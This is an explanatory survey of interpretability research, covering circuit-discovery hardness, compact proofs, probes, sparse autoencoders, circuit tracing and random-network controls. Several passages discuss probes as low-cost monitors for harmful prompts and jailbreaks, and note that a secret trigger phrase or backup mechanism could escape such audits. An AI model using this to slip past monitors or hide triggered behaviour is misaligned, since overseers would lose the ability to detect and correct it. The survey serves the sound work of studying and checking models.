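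A stricter test would refute both. If the network compared *a* with *b*, some activation should be the same when both are off as when both are on, and should change when only one is on, whatever *c* is. No part of this network behaves that way. So a better test can fix the failure here, but black-box evidence cannot separate the two accounts even in principle. A large model has far more places to look and more ways for a wrong account to fit by luck, which is one reason to run the same tests on networks with random weights.

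Better definitions of a good circuit help only if they are strict enough. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, include everything the model uses, and contain nothing superfluous. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that, under the formal versions of these requirements, a circuit that meets all three can contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Removing parts of an incomplete circuit can also make it complete.

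An auditor who stops at a harmless explanation that fits perfectly may miss a second mechanism producing the same output, like the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that ran alongside the two-step one.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even with a perfect definition of a circuit, someone has to find it. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether any much faster method could exist. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers and are also components of language models.

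Adolfi and colleagues' basic problem is to find, for a given network, input and number *u*, a circuit of at most *u* neurons that on its own gives the same output as the network for that input. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

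Finding a circuit that matches the network on *every* input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues placed this problem in a class above NP. They think this difference in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can look right on a test set and be wrong on other inputs.

Finding a circuit appears to be hard even when the circuit is small. Finding ten neurons among 10,000 by trial and error would mean checking about 3 × 10³³ combinations. Ideally, an algorithm's running time would explode only with the size of the circuit and stay manageable as the network grows. But the problem is *W[1]-hard*, which theorists take as strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Keeping the network shallow or its weights small doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues also considered five kinds of approximation and, on the usual assumptions,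 ruled out all of them for finding the smallest circuit.

Some less demanding tasks are easy. One is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which preserves the network's output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. The search starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal still works, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most one step per neuron, but many of the circuit's other neurons may be unnecessary. Finding neurons that are active on one given set of inputs and inactive on another is also easy.

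Popular automated methods work in much the same way, removing a component if the removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits they return often contain unnecessary neurons and fail to match the model on other inputs.

These hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on *some* networks, if the usual conjectures hold, but trained models may not be among them. Satisfiability, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, is also hard in the worst case, yet existing programs solve many large practical examples. Adolfi and colleagues proved that one can translate the single-input circuit problem into satisfiability, so researchers can try those programs on it. They doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods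 often find unfaithful circuits or disagree with each other. This is weak evidence, since a crude method can also fail on an easy problem. Developers can also build networks that are easier to interpret, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models.

### What survives the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a conjecture that theorists had used for decades to argue that problems are hard. ETH stated that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case on formulas with *n* variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows only as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn*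 for every positive *c*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH, and the proof-checking language Lean has verified both refutations.

The circuit results of Adolfi and colleagues are still theorems, because they compare problems with one another without assuming ETH. The NP-completeness results also keep their usual meaning, which depends on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that is still open. A failure of ETH doesn't settle that conjecture, because an algorithm can be much faster than 2ᶜⁿ and still far slower than any fixed power of *n*.

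The W[1]-hardness results lost some of their support when ETH was refuted. ETH implied that no algorithm could find *k* mutually connected points in a network of *n* points in much less than about *n*ᵏ steps, even with any amount of extra time that depends only on *k*. This is the standard W[1]-hard problem, so ETH also implied that W[1]-hard problems stay hard even when *k* is small. That argument no longer works, but Fortnow notes that ETH's consequences may still be true, and theorists still use W[1]-hardness as a sign that a problem is intractable. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) used it two weeks after the refutation to argue that a new algorithm for logical formulas could not be extended much further.

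Any claim that finding a circuit must take time *exponential* in the number of neurons now needs a new proof if it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

None of this gives interpretability researchers a faster tool. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method behind today's practical solvers. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add many variables. Translating a circuit problem would probably add many, since the formula has to describe the arithmetic of every neuron.

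### Explanations that shorten a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input without running the model on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of a model's mechanism to shorten such proofs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, from different random starts, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one and compare the results.

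The models all work in roughly the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Knowing the model's structure lets a proof skip most inputs. The output for an input such as 50, 12, 30, 7 depends on a weighted average over the four positions, and Gross and colleagues proved that mixing 12 and 30 can't cause a mistake that neither causes by itself. If the model is right on 50, 12, 12, 7 and on 50, 30, 30, 7, along with the other simplified versions, it must be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it can assume the worst order for each. Shorter proofs also treat all numbers well below the largest as a group, again assuming the worst.

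| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's structure to simplify the inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof assumes that the model does as badly as possible wherever the explanation doesn't cover its behavior. A poor explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. This means the strength of the guarantee can be used to score explanations, which interpretability otherwise has no way to do. Among proofs that replaced part of the attention head with a simple approximation, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models where the approximation was more accurate.

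The guarantees are averages that treat every input as equally likely. An accuracy of 95.3% still allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 inputs, and an attacker could deliberately choose one of them. A proof also needs an exact definition of success. "Output the largest number" can be defined exactly, but nobody has written a comparable definition of "does not deceive its user".

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which could shift the output by at most 1 unit in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 100. If the effects are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the typical total is only about √100, or 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny models. When they approximated four matrices in the attention head separately, the worst-case error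 was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't add up. If so, many large models may have no short proof of good performance. This is a conjecture, and the models they studied lacked the multi-layer perceptrons found in ordinary language models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this work, has also pursued a weaker kind of guarantee. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they are not. In the example above, this would give an estimate of about 10 instead of a bound of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest that such "heuristic guarantees" might avoid the build-up of errors. Later in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC worked on estimating how often a language model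 will produce a particular rare output. Jones and colleagues describe this as the closest work to their own, but it covered only single-token outputs on artificial prompts.

Presuming independence is reasonable for noise but less so for a hidden tendency. A secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour works because many parts of the network respond to it together. An estimate that treats those parts as independent could put the risk close to zero, unless someone has already found the connection between them.

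## Experiments on methods that read a model's internals

Proofs do not yet work on large models, so researchers have to judge methods for reading those models' internals by experiment. Probes are the easiest to judge, because researchers can count how often a probe's predictions are correct.

### Probes

Suppose a company wants to detect users who ask its model for help with something harmful. It could build a probe in four steps:

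1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record its activations **h** at one layer.
3. Find a list of weights **w**, one for each activation, that makes the weighted sum **w**·**h** high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.
4. Try the probe on new prompts, preferably of a different kind.

Step 3 is a small version of the training that produced the model. The probe turns its sum into a probability,

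*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−**w**·**h**))

and an automatic procedure adjusts **w** to make the correct labels more probable. A prompt has one set of activations for each token, so researchers often use the highest score anywhere in the prompt.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran this experiment in early 2025 on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. To make the task hard, they added *jailbreaks* (wording meant to trick a model into obeying) to some harmful prompts. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The final test used other collections of prompts and jailbreaks that the probe had not been trained on.

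The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, which surprised them. They concluded that companies could already use probes as monitors that need little compute.

Even a very good probe can raise mostly false alarms if harmful prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe flags 99% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company using the probe would still need a second check, but only on about 1% of its traffic instead of all of it.

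Joshi and colleagues warned that an accurate probe may be a poor guide to steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a large difference between probes' accuracy and their steering performance. They tested probes and several other methods on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.940 at detecting the concepts. Wu and colleagues then steered the model along each probe's direction to see whether it would start writing about the concept. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Probes averaged 0.098 on the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

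For example, suppose one activation rises with both harmful intent and prompt length, while a second rises only with length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the effect of length. But steering along the probe's direction raises the first activation and lowers the second, so it also disturbs the model's record of length. A cruder method avoids subtracting one activation from the other. It averages each activation separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then takes the difference between the averages. In *AxBench*, this method scored 0.942 on detecting concepts, about the same as a probe, and 0.239 on steering, which was better than a probe but still poor.

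An accurate probe is therefore good evidence of an association, the lowest step on the ladder that Joshi and colleagues described. An association is enough for monitoring a model, but not for supporting a claim about its mechanisms. A probe also can't support a general claim that a model contains nothing harmful or hidden, because it only looks for things that someone has supplied labelled examples of.

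### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they could in principle reveal features that nobody thought to look for. Training minimises the average, over many activations **x**, of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + |*f*₃| + …)

The first term, the *reconstruction error*, is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the autoencoder's version of them, **x̂**. The second, the *sparsity penalty*, is the total strength of the active features multiplied by a coefficient, λ. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can use any number of features, and nothing in training pushes it toward readable ones. If λ is very large, the total is lowest when every feature is off. The feature directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every *f* tiny and every direction very long. Some newer designs drop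 the penalty and limit the number of active features instead.

An autoencoder's training loss penalises reconstruction error and total feature strength, but neither term measures whether the features are the ones the model uses. Suppose a model has two activations, one for how red a shape is and one for how square it is, and a red square produces the values 3 and 4. An autoencoder with separate "red" and "square" features needs strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single "red square" feature that points along (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of 5. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so if red squares are common, training will favour the combined feature for its lower total strength, even though the model represents the two properties separately.

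In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often autoencoders find the right features, using artificial activations whose true features were known. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They also gave the autoencoders the correct numbers of total and active features. Four modern designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

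The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, since a dangerous tendency may depend on a feature that is rarely active. We can't infer the recovery rate in a real model from this experiment, because its features were independent of one another, while real features often occur together. Results also varied greatly with the autoencoder's design. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered 3 out of 3,200.

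A real model has no answer key, but one can measure how much damage the reconstruction does. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version and let the rest of the model run as usual. They often report the result as *loss recovered*:

1 − (error with reconstruction − original error) / (error with layer wiped out − original error)

This score can make a poor reconstruction look good. In an example from the discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the original model's error is 2, the reconstruction raises it to 3, and wiping out the layer raises it to 13. The loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But errors of 2 and 3 correspond to typical probabilities of about 14% and 5% for the correct next token, so the reconstruction makes the model much worse at predicting it.

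Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performs equally badly. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million features, which reduced GPT-4 to the performance of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders were at 1–10% or worse. These figures rest on rough extrapolation and are dated, since they concern autoencoders from 2024. They also cover only one autoencoder at one layer. Following a computation through the model requires autoencoders at several layers, which may do more damage.

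Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good autoencoder from a deliberately handicapped one. For Gemma 2 2B, they gave each feature a random direction and let training turn it by at most 37 degrees. At one setting, a handicapped autoencoder accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal one. In another test, a language model described a feature and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 88% accurate for the handicapped version and 90% for the normal one. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, the handicapped version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

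The handicap still left plenty of room to learn, because a direction that turns 37 degrees can gain a component 0.6 times its own length in whatever direction training favours. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6, so learned directions do matter. But the fixed random directions matched a normal autoencoder on one test of detecting concepts with a single feature, probably because a few of 73,728 features will fit almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and leave open whether better autoencoders could find the true features.

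### Autoencoders on practical tasks

A fairer test may be whether autoencoders help with something people want to do. DeepMind had used probes built from autoencoder features to detect harmful intent, with disappointing results. Smith and colleagues had reasoned that a probe restricted to a few clean features would not pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of this gap. An ordinary probe also scored 0.04–0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts when it read the autoencoders' reconstruction instead of the real activations, which shows that the autoencoders had lost relevant information.

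One possible explanation for this result is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail this test. Another is that the model may use a few clean concepts that the autoencoder missed or blurred. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture, and said this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They gave more weight to similarly disappointing results from several groups in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

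*AxBench* reported one of those disappointing results. The table gives average scores for some of the methods in the paper. LoRA is a low-compute form of extra training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to learn detection and steering together.

| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
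| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two rows for autoencoders suggest that bad feature names caused much of the trouble with detection. In the first, Wu and colleagues relied on the name that an automatic system had given each feature. In the second, they used labelled examples to choose the feature that detected the concept best, which greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

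Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that *AxBench* had been unfair to autoencoders. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how often each feature was active in posts with each tag. For each forum they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, after dropping rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. They then fixed each matched feature at a high strength while the model answered unrelated questions. For several forums, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

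This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier paper instead of running it on their own topics. Those topics were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. Easier topics can't explain the whole improvement, because autoencoders were now rated nearly as high as prompting for including the concept. The choice of the 50 best matches probably matters more. Wu and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder handles a given concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested how well its best-understood features work. An auditor with a particular worry, such as deception, starts from a given concept, as Wu and colleagues did, and may find that no feature matches it.

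Comparing steering with prompting is also odd for some purposes, because developers train models to follow prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that steering is a kind of "controlled damage" that makes little sense in a product, but they value it as a check on a feature's name. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the name reflects more than a coincidence in the texts someone happened to read.

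Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, try to reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that autoencoders may be weak for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues made a discovery of this kind when one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team fixed the data and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with probes alone. But other researchers have found similar flaws with simpler tools, so this example does not show that finding them requires an autoencoder.

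An autoencoder's features are best treated as hypotheses about a mechanism, which steering can support or refute. They can also expose a flaw in a dataset, but showing that the flaw changed what a model learned requires further evidence. They can't support a claim that something is absent from a model, because the autoencoder may have failed to learn the corresponding feature.

### Circuit tracing

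A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit tracing* tries to supply those connections, and Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-known example. Its main product is the *attribution graph*, a diagram for a single prompt in which arrows show how much each feature contributed to others and to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues made these graphs roughly as follows:

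1. They trained the 30 million features that stand in for the model's neurons. An autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point, but this stand-in imitates the step from a layer's input to what its neurons pass on.
2. They ran the model on one prompt and recorded where its attention heads moved information. They held this pattern fixed in the stand-in.
3. They added correction terms to cover every remaining difference between the stand-in and the real model.
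4. They calculated the contribution of each active feature to each later one. With attention fixed, this is simple multiplication: if "Dallas" has a strength of 4 and its connection to "Texas" is 0.5, it adds 2 to "Texas".
5. They removed weak connections, grouped similar features and gave each group a name.
6. They tested the resulting story by changing the corresponding activations in the real model.

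One graph showed Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

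This is strong evidence for a claim about mechanism, because a change made at the line break altered both the last word and the words leading up to it. The researchers had also set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead, and found the opposite, so it is less likely that they interpreted the graph to fit their own theory.

The graphs leave out a lot, partly because of how they are built. Because step 2 holds attention fixed, a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The correction terms in step 3 have no interpretation, so when they are large, much of the computation is left unexplained. The graphs also show only active features, but a model may not have refused a request because something switched a feature off.

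Each graph covers one prompt, and reading it took a few hours even when the prompt had only tens of words. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, but the researchers chose the prompts and judged success themselves, and the published examples come from the successful cases. A graph that passes the test in step 6 supports a mechanism claim about that prompt and perhaps others like it, but it cannot support an absence claim, because a harmful mechanism could be in the correction terms or inactive on the traced prompts.

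Some of these limits come from using the stand-in. If Shone and Dunlap (2026) are right that single neurons are mostly readable, researchers could trace circuits through the model's own neurons without a stand-in or its correction terms, though they would still have to explain attention.

### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

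Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should test their methods on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds a convincing explanation there, its explanations of trained networks deserve less trust. The paper collects many cases in which this happened.

Several methods for interpreting models can give plausible results even when the model's weights are random. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image models and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model, could still look plausible. Studies from 2018 and 2019 found that probes could recover information about language from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features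 for random language models. An exhaustive search of toy networks that year found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks.

A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so its activations still depend on the words in the text, and a probe or autoencoder can pick up that dependence. In *AxBench*, a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.940 for probes. If a probe succeeds by picking up on the words in the input, it can still serve as a monitor, as long as it works on new prompts, but its success is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

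The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, and score every explanation in the same way. If *k* of the random copies do at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* below the customary 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

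They tried the test on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. These results show that guessing was the wrong baseline. They do not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one, and the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

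A third experiment had a more encouraging result. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's initial representations of the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The clear gap between the final trained and random layers shows that the model had learned some geography beyond what the initial representations contained.

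The test takes little compute because the random copies don't need training. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, or compare the network with an earlier stage of its training, depending on what they want to rule out. But Méloux and colleagues call the test a low bar. It can show that an explanation does better than chance, but several incompatible explanations might all do that.

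They illustrate this with a network that has two internal switches, *A* and *B*. Each copies the input, and the output is on if either switch is on. One researcher turns *B* off, sees that the network still works, and concludes that *A* is the circuit. Another turns *A* off and concludes that it is *B*. Both circuits are equally small and equally accurate, so choosing the simpler explanation doesn't settle the disagreement. Forcing *A* on while the input is off turns the output on, which the *B*-only explanation doesn't predict. Forcing *B* on refutes the *A*-only explanation in the same way, so a correct explanation has to include both switches.

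An auditor might remove one component and wrongly conclude that the problem is solved, when a backup can still cause it. In real networks, researchers have removed components that seemed important and found that others made up for the loss. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal every backup. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in their papers exactly what they are explaining, how uncertain the explanation is and which alternative explanations remain. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

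Random networks cast less doubt on the best results from circuit tracing, because a random network does not write couplets and so has no rhyme to redirect from "rabbit" to "green". But the problem of the two switches still applies. Changing the "rabbit" feature showed that it affects the rhyme, but the model may have other ways to plan one.

### Training models to be readable

All these methods start with a finished model that nobody designed to be read. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits instead trains models to be easier to read. These models resemble GPT-2, a language model from 2019, except that each neuron has only a few dozen connections rather than thousands.

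The circuit for closing quotation marks was the clearest result. Working out what type of data a variable holds was a harder case. For example, a Python program might define a variable called "current" as an empty set and use it several lines later. In the sparse model, one attention operation copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set. When the name appears again, a second operation uses the name to find that place and copies the type back. OpenAI calls this explanation partial, though it predicts the model's behaviour.

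Sparse training makes a model easier to read but less capable. Developers can recover only part of the lost capability by training and running a larger model, and OpenAI says that ordinary networks are fundamentally more efficient to use. If only one company adopted sparse training, it would be at a disadvantage against its rivals.

These experiments give better evidence about mechanisms than most other methods do, because the researchers could show that a circuit was both sufficient and necessary for a behavior. But the evidence is narrower. The researchers hand-picked simple tasks, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of even these models remain unexplained. Anyone claiming that something is absent from a model would have to explain those parts too.

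OpenAI sees two ways to reduce this disadvantage. Developers could train readable models more efficiently, or they could extract sparse circuits from existing ordinary models, which would avoid the loss of capability. After extracting a circuit, researchers would have to show that the original model actually uses it. The two-switch example shows why matching the model's output would not be enough.

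## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read directly

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks that ordinary models may need neither special training nor a stand-in, because most of their neurons are already readable. He argued this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He is partly arguing against his own earlier views. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and he had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

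### Cats, cars and dogs

That neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that early interpretability researchers used as a standard test case. They took the neuron's two responses as a sign of superposition.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite it, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

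The old explanation relied on a tool that adjusts an artificial image to maximize the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training set contained so many cats and dogs that these images showed whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's newer version of the tool keeps the artificial image's activations close to those that real photographs produce, and he also looked at what inhibits the neuron most. The V-shape explanation is better than the old one because it predicts how the neuron responds to pictures without cats or cars, such as pictures of flames.

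*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, his new explanation is that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example. The evidence for superposition from image models was therefore weaker than its reputation suggested, though this doesn't rule out superposition in other networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had made the general case for it using small artificial networks.

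### The last layer of InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding later improvements designed to help deep networks learn. In these versions, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

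He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Leiphone describes a more extreme test in which he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One of the ten became a general detector of curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the ten should have held mixtures of unrelated features instead.

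This is a sensible test because the two theories predict different results, but it may be an easy one for Cammarata's side. Superposition needs features that are seldom active together, and most photographs contain plenty of curves and round shapes, so an early layer that detects them is one of the least likely places to find it. Language models are a harder case because they store a huge number of rarely used facts.

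### What "90% of neuron poles" means

In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and combines them into one activation:

*a* = *u* × *g* / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

The first sum, *g*, acts as a gate. When it is far below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever *u* is. When *g* is 3, a *u* of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and a *u* of −2 gives about −5.7. The neuron then multiplies its activation by its own fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. A *neuron pole* is one of the two signs the activation can have. A positive activation adds a multiple of the fixed list and a negative one subtracts it, so the two poles can do different jobs.

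Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ.

Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until he noticed that they often came just before the word "boat". The tool didn't detect this pattern because it analyzed only the preceding text. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept this one because early reviewers wanted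 a rough number.

Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. But the models, tools and scoring rules have all changed since then, so the rise to 90% can't show how much of the earlier difficulty came from the networks themselves.

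Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

This idea is open to doubt because almost any two things can be linked in enough steps. In Leiphone's illustration, a neuron for rapeseed flowers branches out to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Such an explanation is weak evidence if someone came up with it after learning that the neuron responds to broccoli. Cammarata has better evidence because he watched neurons develop during training, and he says the pattern held everywhere he looked. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers could look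 at a half-trained neuron and predict what it would respond to next.

### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues published the technical results in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They examined another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture of experts*. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the others to zero, the model's error rose by only 2.9%.

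If the original error were 2, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small loss on ordinary text, but a small average increase in error can include a large failure on rare text. The average would rise by the same amount if the probability of the correct token fell about 330-fold on 1% of tokens and did not change on the rest.

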